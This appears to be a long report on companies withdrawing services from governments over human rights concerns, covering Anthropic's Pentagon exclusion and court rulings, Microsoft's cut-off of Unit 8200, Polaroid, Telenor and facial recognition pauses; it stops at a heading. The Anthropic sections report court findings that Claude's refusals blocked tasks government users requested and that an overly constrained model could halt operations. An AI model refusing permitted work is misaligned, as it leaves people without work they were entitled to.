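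Finally, the government acted before Anthropic had a chance to answer the accusations and explain that it had no way to reach a model already running on military systems. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of altered updates. Lin saw this change as a sign that the government had found its reasons after it acted.

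Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for agencies that had taken no part in the ban and, on one of the claims, for some that had taken only interim steps.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, they refused to suspend the exclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic elsewhere.

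Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not think the 2018 act required a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he did not doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

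In the majority's view, Anthropic decides through training what Claude will refuse. The company has no remote "kill switch", but the majority did not find this decisive, because the Pentagon needs new versions and cannot use AI that is "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted several occasions when Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested. Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

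The majority also accepted Hegseth's wish for a clean break instead of a slow and uncertain examination of every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. It held that any error in failing to give advance notice had done no harm. Anthropic had received the Pentagon's supporting material on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth had turned down its request for reconsideration on June 3.

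On free speech, the majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 act lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean something subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress had meant the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

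#### How far the two laws explain the split

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the definitions do not fully explain why the courts disagreed about speech, since both had Michael's memorandum, in which he listed both the refusal and the publicity. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth and an order to boycott a company, which look much more like punishment than a decision about military software does. A developer that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why may find it very hard to prove whether the government punished it for the refusal or for the explanation.

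Henderson's worry about other suppliers is well founded. Every AI developer shapes what its models will refuse, so almost any of them could qualify as a risk on the majority's reading. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty this creates for contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

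The majority was right, though, that a model can fail a user without sabotage. Nobody intended Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an attack, and a refusal in combat could get people killed. But the Pentagon had a milder way to protect itself. As the California court stressed, it tests each new version of Claude before using it and decides when to install it. Testing cannot cover every situation in a war, whichever supplier's model the Pentagon uses.

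#### What has happened since

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November and recorded no settlement.

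For now, Anthropic can compete for civilian government work, and military contractors can use Claude in their other business. The Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude for the department's work.

### What the refusal cost, and who replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's post, so the Pentagon could show that another leading developer would sign. Agreements with eight companies for the Pentagon's classified networks followed on May 1, about nine weeks later, but installing the replacements took much longer than signing the agreements.

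Anthropic's losses are hard to measure. Reuters reported in September that the company put its lost business at billions of dollars and said the designation had hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing. In the California case, Anthropic forecast that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Lin halted the broadest measures after a month, so the actual loss was probably well below that forecast.

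Some losses are more definite. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, including whatever remained of the $200 million agreement. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Contractors that had built Claude into their products had to redesign them to keep their military work.

The government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, pointing to news reports of its growing revenue in April and June and to its higher valuation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The growth is also poor evidence that refusing the Pentagon was good for business, since customers may have just wanted Anthropic's newer models.

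Even the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, according to press reports cited in the California case. The docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the military services and a group of Catholic theologians. Their support may have helped Anthropic's reputation, but it did not persuade two of the three judges in Washington.

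### How the refusal measures up to the UN procedure

Anthropic's handling of its two red lines was largely consistent with the UN Guiding Principles. It acted on potential harm without waiting for evidence that the Pentagon was misusing Claude. Both harms would have been severe, because a wrongful killing cannot be undone and mass surveillance could affect millions of people. Anthropic raised its concerns while it was negotiating a new deployment, when its leverage should have been greatest, and spent three months looking for acceptable wording. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue, so the relationship was not crucial to the company. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

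Anthropic was less successful at the next step, building more leverage by working with others, because its main competitors signed.

The red lines' bigger weakness is what they left out. The ban on mass surveillance did not protect Iranians or Venezuelans. Because the other red line covered only autonomous weapons, Claude could help the military choose targets as long as people decided to attack. Under the Guiding Principles, an officer's approval does not make a wrongful strike less severe.

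A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew public attention to this gap. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch said investigators should examine it as a possible war crime. In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, and that such a use would not have violated the company's red lines.

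Amodei was probably right about the red lines, but relying on them is a problem because a client can obey every limit in a supplier's policy and still use the model in an operation that kills children. The test in the Guiding Principles is whether the company's product played a part in the harm. If it did, Anthropic would be at least directly linked to the deaths, whatever its policy allowed.

If Anthropic does not know whether anyone used Claude to select or check the target, it should try to find out. It could ask the Pentagon and Palantir, seek advice from independent experts on the laws of war, and publish what it learned. The Pentagon might well refuse to answer, especially after expelling the company. But Anthropic had accepted work on classified systems knowing that it could not see how the military used Claude. In February, Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular operation,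 perhaps to calm the Pentagon. But a supplier following the Guiding Principles should be ready to object when there is credible evidence of an unlawful attack.

In June, the Pentagon was still using Claude, and Anthropic had offered its engineers' help during the transition. If the company had found that Claude was contributing to unlawful strikes, it should have stopped that help, even in the middle of an orderly handover. But although the government had expelled Anthropic, the company was not free to leave at once, because Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out.

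## What happened when Microsoft cut services to an Israeli military unit?

Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, chose to cut services to a military client. On September 25, 2025, it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry but kept the rest of the relationship. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* called this the first known case of a US technology giant halting services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

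### The first review

The Associated Press had already reported in February 2025 that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP story republished by SecurityWeek, adds that internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an unnamed outside firm for more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service.

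The disputed data turned out to be in Microsoft's own data centers, so the servers and government cloud that Microsoft said it could not see do not explain what the review missed. Microsoft had also pointed out that militaries typically use their own software, or a defense supplier's, for surveillance, which may well be true, but Unit 8200 still needed somewhere to store the recordings.

### What the journalists found

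On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and *The Guardian* obtained leaked Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions. Sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour".

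The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had stored 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. In the West Bank it often served as a basis for arrests. One officer said that when the army has no good reason to arrest someone, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Both accounts may be true, but saving lives would not justify recording a whole population or inventing grounds for arrest.

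The two sides disagree most about what Microsoft knew. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from the company and the unit were then in daily contact as they worked on a separate area within Azure. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

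Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only 10 minutes, and that the company had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military first said that it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it said that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and never had. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its records a few weeks later.

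### The basis for the cut-off

On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and said its standard terms of service prohibited the use that the journalists had described. Covington's team examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's data. By September 25, Smith had reported evidence supporting "elements" of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, but he did not name the unit. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a report in *The Guardian* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials a week earlier that Unit 8200 had violated its terms.

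The contract gave Microsoft a fairly simple basis for acting. The company did not have to decide whether Israeli law allowed the surveillance or whether a particular airstrike was a war crime, because its ban on mass surveillance of civilians applies to every customer. But relying on the contract also kept the inquiry narrow, since investigators could establish that a client stored civilians' calls without asking who was arrested or killed as a result.

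Smith said Microsoft relied on journalists because customer privacy kept it from seeing what their sources knew, but this is only partly convincing. Some of those sources worked at Microsoft, the leaked documents were Microsoft's own, and Covington confirmed parts of the story from ordinary business records. Microsoft could therefore have learned a good deal in the spring without reading a customer's files. Billing records show only how much a client stores, and 11,500 terabytes could be drone video or backups, but Microsoft could have compared the bills with what its engineers had heard from the unit.

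A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice center, cites Microsoft's first review as an example of ineffective human rights due diligence and suggests that the company may be unable to identify other serious violations. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that years of reports on Israeli surveillance had given Microsoft ample reason to conduct heightened due diligence. Microsoft began its second review only after journalists supplied what the company called "additional and precise allegations".

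### What the cut-off changed

The archive had reportedly left the Netherlands before Microsoft disabled anything. Ynetnews relayed reports that the data had been moved hastily and might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft's June 2026 report cites "public reporting" that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing platform. If those reports are right, Microsoft ended its own part in storing the calls, but the surveillance may have continued with little interruption.

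An Israeli security official, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the move caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, but the official had an obvious reason to play down the loss. *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Bet Levi, 2025), published in the Israeli daily *Israel Hayom*, says the decision raised questions about the military's capabilities in the war and its dependence on American companies. The cut-off may have made Israel more wary of foreign suppliers even if it did not disrupt any operation.

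The ministry also kept most of what it had bought. Investors said the military had at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions. Microsoft declined to answer when the AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another subscription. In June 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation. The AP had originally linked translation, among other services, to the processing of intercepted calls, so the ministry still had at least one tool it could use for that purpose.

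No public evidence shows where the archive is now, whether copies exist, or whether Unit 8200 stopped recording anyone. The claim that the unit used the calls to plan airstrikes relies on intelligence sources whom outsiders cannot question. Microsoft's investigators never opened the recordings, so they could not check the claim against them.

### How people judged it

Amnesty International welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The day after the announcement, Human Rights Watch and five other organizations wrote to Microsoft, calling the decision a positive step and asking the company to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuse. Hossam Nasr, a fired Microsoft employee and an organizer of the campaign No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win"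 but said it affected only "a small subset of services".

Some of Microsoft's shareholders thought its critics were singling out Israel. JLens, a Jewish investor network affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed a 2025 shareholder proposal on the company's due diligence, calling it "clearly politically-motivated" and aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. But the proposal's request was general. It asked how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products, according to the *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* from PRI, a network of responsible investors. The proposal's supporters later cited examples including a Chinese surveillance company and US immigration enforcement. JLens's objection is stronger if campaigners would accept conduct from other governments that they condemn in Israel's, but that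 would be a reason to review those governments' contracts too.

Microsoft's board also opposed the proposal. According to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025), the board said the company already had a "robust" due diligence program aligned with the UN Guiding Principles and cited outside evaluations of it. The proposal failed on December 5, 2025, with 26.34 percent of the vote. The 60 investors who filed it held about $80 million in stock, so most of its support came from other shareholders.

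### New checks and new complaints

In November 2025, Smith told employees that they could use a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, to report suspected misuse of Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wished. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) reproduces the message, which also promised stronger checks before entering contracts that carry human rights risks. The channel addresses a weakness in the first review, which apparently missed things that some Microsoft staff knew about Unit 8200. It will help only if employees trust the company's promise not to retaliate.

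In May 2026, news outlets reported that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli business. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that outsiders had to infer the connection between the firing and the investigation. Shortly before those reports, EFF and four other groups had asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

The company closed the investigation in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced changes in five areas:

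- stricter human rights checks before national security contracts
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US
- periodic reviews of its usage and national security policies when a project or political circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- more ways for employees to raise concerns

The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft wants employees to know how to handle clearance requirements. The company did not explain what had gone wrong. One possible problem is that an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a client is doing but be unable to tell headquarters. A new reporting portal would not solve that unless Microsoft also refused work that its compliance staff could not examine.

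Microsoft set no deadlines for most of these changes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes the company for this and for not saying whether anyone had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the report leaves out the staff departures in Israel. Microsoft promised in August 2025 to share the review's factual findings with the public, and a summary that repeats the September announcement hardly does that.

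In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Eko filed a complaint against Microsoft with the privacy regulator in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. The Irish Examiner reports that the groups represent Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and EU residents who communicate with people there. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) says the complaint cites Microsoft employees who allege that the company helped remove evidence from European data centers. Microsoft disputed the council's claims about its inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). The regulator said it was assessing the complaint, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*.

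A second complaint, on December 7, 2026, concerns a service that Microsoft may find much harder to withdraw. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that Eko and the Dutch group The Rights Forum asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Microsoft servers that allegedly support Al Munasseq. Palestinians must use this Israeli military app to request permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. Switching off the servers without warning might leave a patient unable to request permission to reach a hospital, but by keeping them running, Microsoft may be supporting a system that controls where people can go.

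Shareholders were scheduled to vote on another due diligence proposal on December 8, 2026. This time its sponsors held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares.

### How Microsoft's decision measures up to the UN procedure

Microsoft has not said publicly whether it caused, contributed to or was directly linked to harm in the Unit 8200 case. Its June report says that its risk assessments cover all three kinds of involvement. The company accepts that evidence supports parts of the reporting, so it was probably at least directly linked to a serious violation of privacy.

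Whether Microsoft contributed to the surveillance depends largely on what its staff knew. If engineers helped build a special area for an archive they had good reason to think held civilians' calls, Microsoft helped make the surveillance possible. The case is much weaker if they thought they were testing data security. Covington read internal emails and messages, so Microsoft may already know what its staff understood, and it could publish a finding without revealing anything in the ministry's files. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) reports a coalition's broader claim that there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that Microsoft's Israeli contracts contribute to genocide and other atrocity crimes. The evidence on Dutch storage alone cannot establish that claim.

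Microsoft discussed its decision with the ministry and heard its side. With hundreds of subscriptions still in place, it could also have made some of them conditional on a commitment to end the mass recording, or on an independent check that the work had not moved to another account. The June report mentions no such demand. Israel might have refused, and threatening the cybersecurity services would have put civilians at risk, but Microsoft could have threatened to withdraw other services. Disabling the storage quickly was reasonable given the severity of the abuse, but it gave the ministry little reason to stop the surveillance if another cloud company would store the calls.

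The formal notice to Israel in September probably did not enable the data transfer, which had reportedly begun soon after the August 6 story. Microsoft took seven weeks after that story to cut off services. Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) quotes Eko's allegation that Microsoft "rapidly offloaded vast quantities" of the data in this period. If so, Microsoft helped move the data. Even if it did not, it could have considered temporarily blocking large transfers while it checked the story. Deleting the recordings would have destroyed evidence. A temporary block would have been a drastic step against a government on unproven allegations, but it might have kept the recordings within reach of European regulators.

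The June report does not mention remedy for the people whose calls the unit stored. Under the Guiding Principles, Microsoft is expected to provide remedy only if it contributed to the abuse. The company cannot realistically contact millions of people whose recordings it has never opened, but it could preserve its business records, cooperate with regulators and publish enough of Covington's findings for those people to use in a complaint. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022, according to +972 Magazine, that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Palestinians could complain to European regulators because the calls were stored in Europe, but they may have no equivalent wherever the archive went next.

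## What do earlier withdrawals and divestments show?

Microsoft's cut-off is too recent to show its long-term effect on Palestinians, but companies have been withdrawing from repressive governments for half a century. For each withdrawal, we can ask what the abuse was, what the company tried first, what it withdrew, who replaced it, and what changed for the people affected. The last two questions are usually the hardest to answer because companies seldom investigate what happened after they left.

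### Polaroid in South Africa

Apartheid South Africa required Black people to carry a passbook containing their photograph and personal history at all times. The government used it to impose curfews and control where they lived and traveled. In 1970, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, two Black employees of the instant-camera company Polaroid in Massachusetts, discovered that the government was using the company's products to make passbook photographs. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* recounts that they formed a group of that name and demanded that Polaroid stop all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended.

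The dispute centered on the ID-2, which quickly produced identity documents that were hard to forge. Polaroid at first denied the charge. According to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, a company officer wrote in a memorandum that there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government used the ID-2 for its apartheid program. The officer pointed out that Polaroid sold the system only to an independent local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, which resold it to industrial firms for employee badges.

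*Polaroid in Südafrika* (Jelonnek, 2019) quotes a March 1971 magazine article by Daniel Schechter, who counted 65 of the systems sold in South Africa at $7,200 each, twice the US price. Schechter wrote that Polaroid eventually had to admit that the machines helped maintain apartheid and that the South African army and air force had bought some. He openly sided with the protesters, but Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras* also called their charges "embarrassingly accurate".

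#### The experiment of 1971

Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, asked a group of Black and white employees to study the case in South Africa and promised to carry out whatever they decided. They agreed unanimously that Polaroid should stop selling to the South African government but continue its other business there. The company then banned sales to all government bodies, including the military and police. It also promised better pay and more training for its distributor's Black workers, in what Jones describes in the *Boston Art Review* as a one-year scheme. Polaroid announced this "experiment" in full-page advertisements in major newspapers and 20 Black weeklies.

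Polaroid had a serious argument for staying in South Africa. In an earlier advertisement, it said "We abhor apartheid" and that it wanted to find the best solution for Black South Africans rather than decide hastily. According to Jelonnek, the company hoped that better conditions at one firm would influence others and gradually weaken apartheid. Land also had a less noble reason, since he expected giving in to bring "a series of new demands".

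The protesters rejected the experiment and called for a boycott of Polaroid. In a statement to supporters, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970) said nobody could begin to deal with racism in Polaroid or the United States while both supported apartheid. Williams argued against the company's plan before a US House committee in 1971, and Hunter did so at the United Nations.

Polaroid had no factories in South Africa and made only a small share of its sales there, so it could leave at little financial cost but also had little influence over the government. Raises for workers at Frank & Hirsch, its distributor there, did not stop the police from demanding their passbooks.

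#### The exit of 1977

Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government depended on Frank & Hirsch, a distributor that Polaroid did not own. In 1977, the *Boston Globe* reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch had been selling Polaroid film to the government, which used it for passbooks. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the sales. On November 21, the company decided to end all business with South Africa. GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa* calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave the country for political reasons.

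Polaroid had a clear prohibition and a severe penalty for breaking it, but apparently no reliable way to detect a breach. An AI developer that bans police surveillance in its contract with an integrator could make the same mistake. Polaroid's 1970 denial should have been a warning, because it also relied on the distributor's account of who the customers were.

After Polaroid left, South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986, according to Mait in *Polaroid's Experiment in South Africa*, so the government evidently found other ways to take the passbook photographs. Polaroid had more influence on other Americans. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a business history of the episode, concludes that engagement with apartheid proved futile, but it credits Polaroid's initiatives with leading other American companies to question their presence in South Africa. It also credits them with inspiring student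 divestment campaigns and the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code that asked American companies to treat their South African workers as they would workers at home.

Polaroid's withdrawal did not cause everything that followed. Many other people were campaigning against apartheid, and the experiment, which the protesters opposed, inspired some of the imitators.

### Telenor in Myanmar

When Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran a mobile network there with about 18 million users. The most detailed public account of its departure is *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) by the Norwegian National Contact Point, Norway's official body for complaints under the OECD Guidelines.

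The new military government, or junta, wanted two things from Telenor. One was historical data on particular customers, such as call logs and locations. Telenor received 70 such requests in 2019, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021, each of which could cover several people. It had refused some requests before the coup but complied with every one afterward. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK put the number of customers affected at about 1,300.

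The junta also wanted Telenor to activate equipment for listening to live calls. Telenor had bought, installed and tested the equipment under earlier governments but had never activated it. Doing so would have broken Norwegian and EU sanctions, and Telenor regarded it as a red line.

Before the coup, Telenor had pressed the authorities for legal safeguards on interception and published figures on their requests for data. It stopped publishing information on requests in mid-February 2021, when it learned that further disclosure could endanger its staff.

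#### The sale

Telenor considered returning its license to the government, switching the network off at once, or selling the business, and chose to sell. In a 2021 statement, Telenor called this the "least detrimental solution" because it would keep customers, banks and hospitals connected and preserve its employees' jobs. In July 2021, it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. According to Telenor (2025), the price was $50 million when the sale was completed in March 2022.

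Telenor had said the sale would preserve an operator independent of the military. By November 2021, it knew the junta would probably insist on a local majority owner. The eventual partner was Shwe Byain Phyu Group, a Myanmar conglomerate with close ties to the junta. Telenor ran an integrity check on the conglomerate but never spoke to it. Telenor still concluded it had no alternative to the sale.

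The new owners received the interception equipment and the customer data stored in Myanmar. Telenor's contract with M1 did not require the buyer to adopt any human rights policies. M1 had said only orally that it aimed to continue Telenor's human rights work.

#### Why critics call the exit harmful

On July 27, 2021, the research group SOMO complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 civil society organizations in Myanmar, whose names it kept secret for their safety. They said that Telenor had not properly assessed the danger to its customers, consulted the people at risk or disclosed enough about the sale. In December, they asked whether they could trust Telenor not to transfer any customer data while the case was open. Telenor delayed formal mediation, citing the safety of its staff. The talks began in June 2022, three months after the new owners took control of the data.

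The contact point largely agreed with the complaint. It found that Telenor should have reassessed the danger to customers when it learned of the local partner, and should have required M1 to adopt human rights policies. It also found that Telenor was wrong to always put its own employees first. The company had not helped at-risk customers protect themselves, and it had no exit plan before the coup.

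The lack of a plan is the most damaging of these findings because the warning signs were clear. In January 2021, a consultancy that Telenor had hired reported that the authorities' demands had become more severe and more frequent over the previous year. Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data while deleting it was still safe, or taught dissidents what a phone company can reveal about them. These steps became much harder after the coup.

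#### Telenor's defense

Telenor told Reuters that its employees "risked imprisonment, torture or the death penalty" if the company disobeyed the military's orders, and that it had no real choice. It had considered deleting the customer data, but its data center was in an area under martial law. Deletion would have taken time, and the military would probably have noticed before the staff finished.

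In its reply to the contact point, Telenor (2025) argued that an employer cannot give instructions that put its workers' lives at direct risk. It added that until 2022 or 2023, international human rights frameworks did not formally call for companies to plan their exit before entering a market. Telenor also said the contact point had overlooked confidential evidence. The contact point had refused to accept evidence it could not share with the complainants, so it never saw some of Telenor's risk assessments.

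Telenor's defense is strong for the weeks after the coup, when a manager in Oslo could hardly order a technician in Yangon to risk execution. It is much weaker for the years before, when staff faced no such threat. Telenor's point about the frameworks is fair, but the company had installed interception equipment and sworn never to activate it, so it could have foreseen without a United Nations document that the army might insist on its use.

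Other ways for Telenor to leave Myanmar might not have been safe either. If Telenor had switched off the network, 18 million people would have lost their connection, and the servers holding call records would still have been in the country. In a 2022 memorandum, Telenor and the complainants agreed that every option the company had considered carried severe risks.

#### The legal consequences

The Telenor case involved two harms, which accounts often conflate. While it was still operating, Telenor gave the junta information on particular people. When it sold the business, it left data and equipment behind. The OECD complaint was mainly about the sale, but the lawsuit that followed is about the information Telenor handed over.

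*Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026) reports that the suit against Telenor began in April 2026 on behalf of 1,253 former customers, who want 100,000 kroner each, or about 125 million kroner in total. The leading plaintiff is the artist Thazin Nyunt Aung. Myanmar's junta imprisoned her husband, the politician Phyo Zeya Thaw, a few weeks after Telenor handed over his phone data, and later hanged him.

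The order of events does not prove that the data led the junta to him. The contact point thought Telenor's records had probably been "part of a puzzle" that could help the authorities find people, but it did not examine individual cases, which a court would have to do.

In September 2026, a Norwegian district court allowed the class action to proceed, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor appealed, arguing that the case did not meet the legal conditions for a class action. The same month, Norwegian police searched the company's headquarters. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) reports that the police suspect Telenor of aiding and abetting crimes against humanity and are investigating whether it needed a permit to transfer the surveillance equipment. Telenor said it was cooperating and that no individual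 was under investigation.

SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* reported that a parliamentary committee was moving toward an inquiry into the Norwegian state's role as Telenor's majority owner.

Telenor's former customers have received little so far. The company paid for an independent study of digital risks in Myanmar and agreed to explore a relief fund. The complainants proposed that Telenor contribute $180 million, or $10 per customer, for uses including secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor wanted to limit the fund to raising awareness of digital risks, and the mediation ended without agreement.

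### Facial recognition and surveillance technology

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three American companies restricted their facial recognition businesses within four days. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on June 8 that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition service. On June 11, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law, grounded in human rights, to govern it.

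The companies were responding to a real danger. Researchers had found that some commercial systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. But a more accurate system can also help police identify everyone at a lawful protest, so a pause that ends when accuracy improves would address only the danger of errors.

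Each company later took a different course. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, but Amazon said this did not mean it had broken its moratorium. *The Verge* reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would include facial matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the system was neither general-purpose nor a tool of mass surveillance. Microsoft tightened its rules in 2022 and 2024, but its 2020 pledge did not cover police outside the United States.

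The words "general-purpose" and "US police" therefore greatly limited the commitments. IBM had not promised that it would never again help a police force match faces, though a reader of the 2020 headlines might have thought so.

The pauses also did little to reduce the supply of facial recognition to police. Forces could still buy it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, and Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police. Congress passed no law regulating police use of the technology in the five years after the pauses began, although supporters could reply that the companies had wanted to give it time to do so.

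#### Microsoft's stake in AnyVision

Microsoft had already divested from one facial recognition company. In 2019, its venture fund bought a minority stake in AnyVision, an Israeli start-up. NBC News then reported that AnyVision's technology powered a secret surveillance project in the West Bank. Microsoft hired former US attorney general Eric Holder and his law firm, Covington & Burling, which would investigate Unit 8200's use of Azure six years later.

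In March 2020, Microsoft and AnyVision announced that investigators had found no evidence that AnyVision's technology powered a mass surveillance program in the West Bank, though Israel did use it at border crossings. Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It said that a minority investor lacks the oversight and control that such sensitive technology needs.

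This was a sensible reason to stop investing, but the sale took nothing away from the Israeli authorities. AnyVision kept its technology and customers, and in 2021 it raised $235 million from other investors. The change of shareholders probably made no difference to Palestinians at checkpoints.

#### Sandvine's departure from 56 countries

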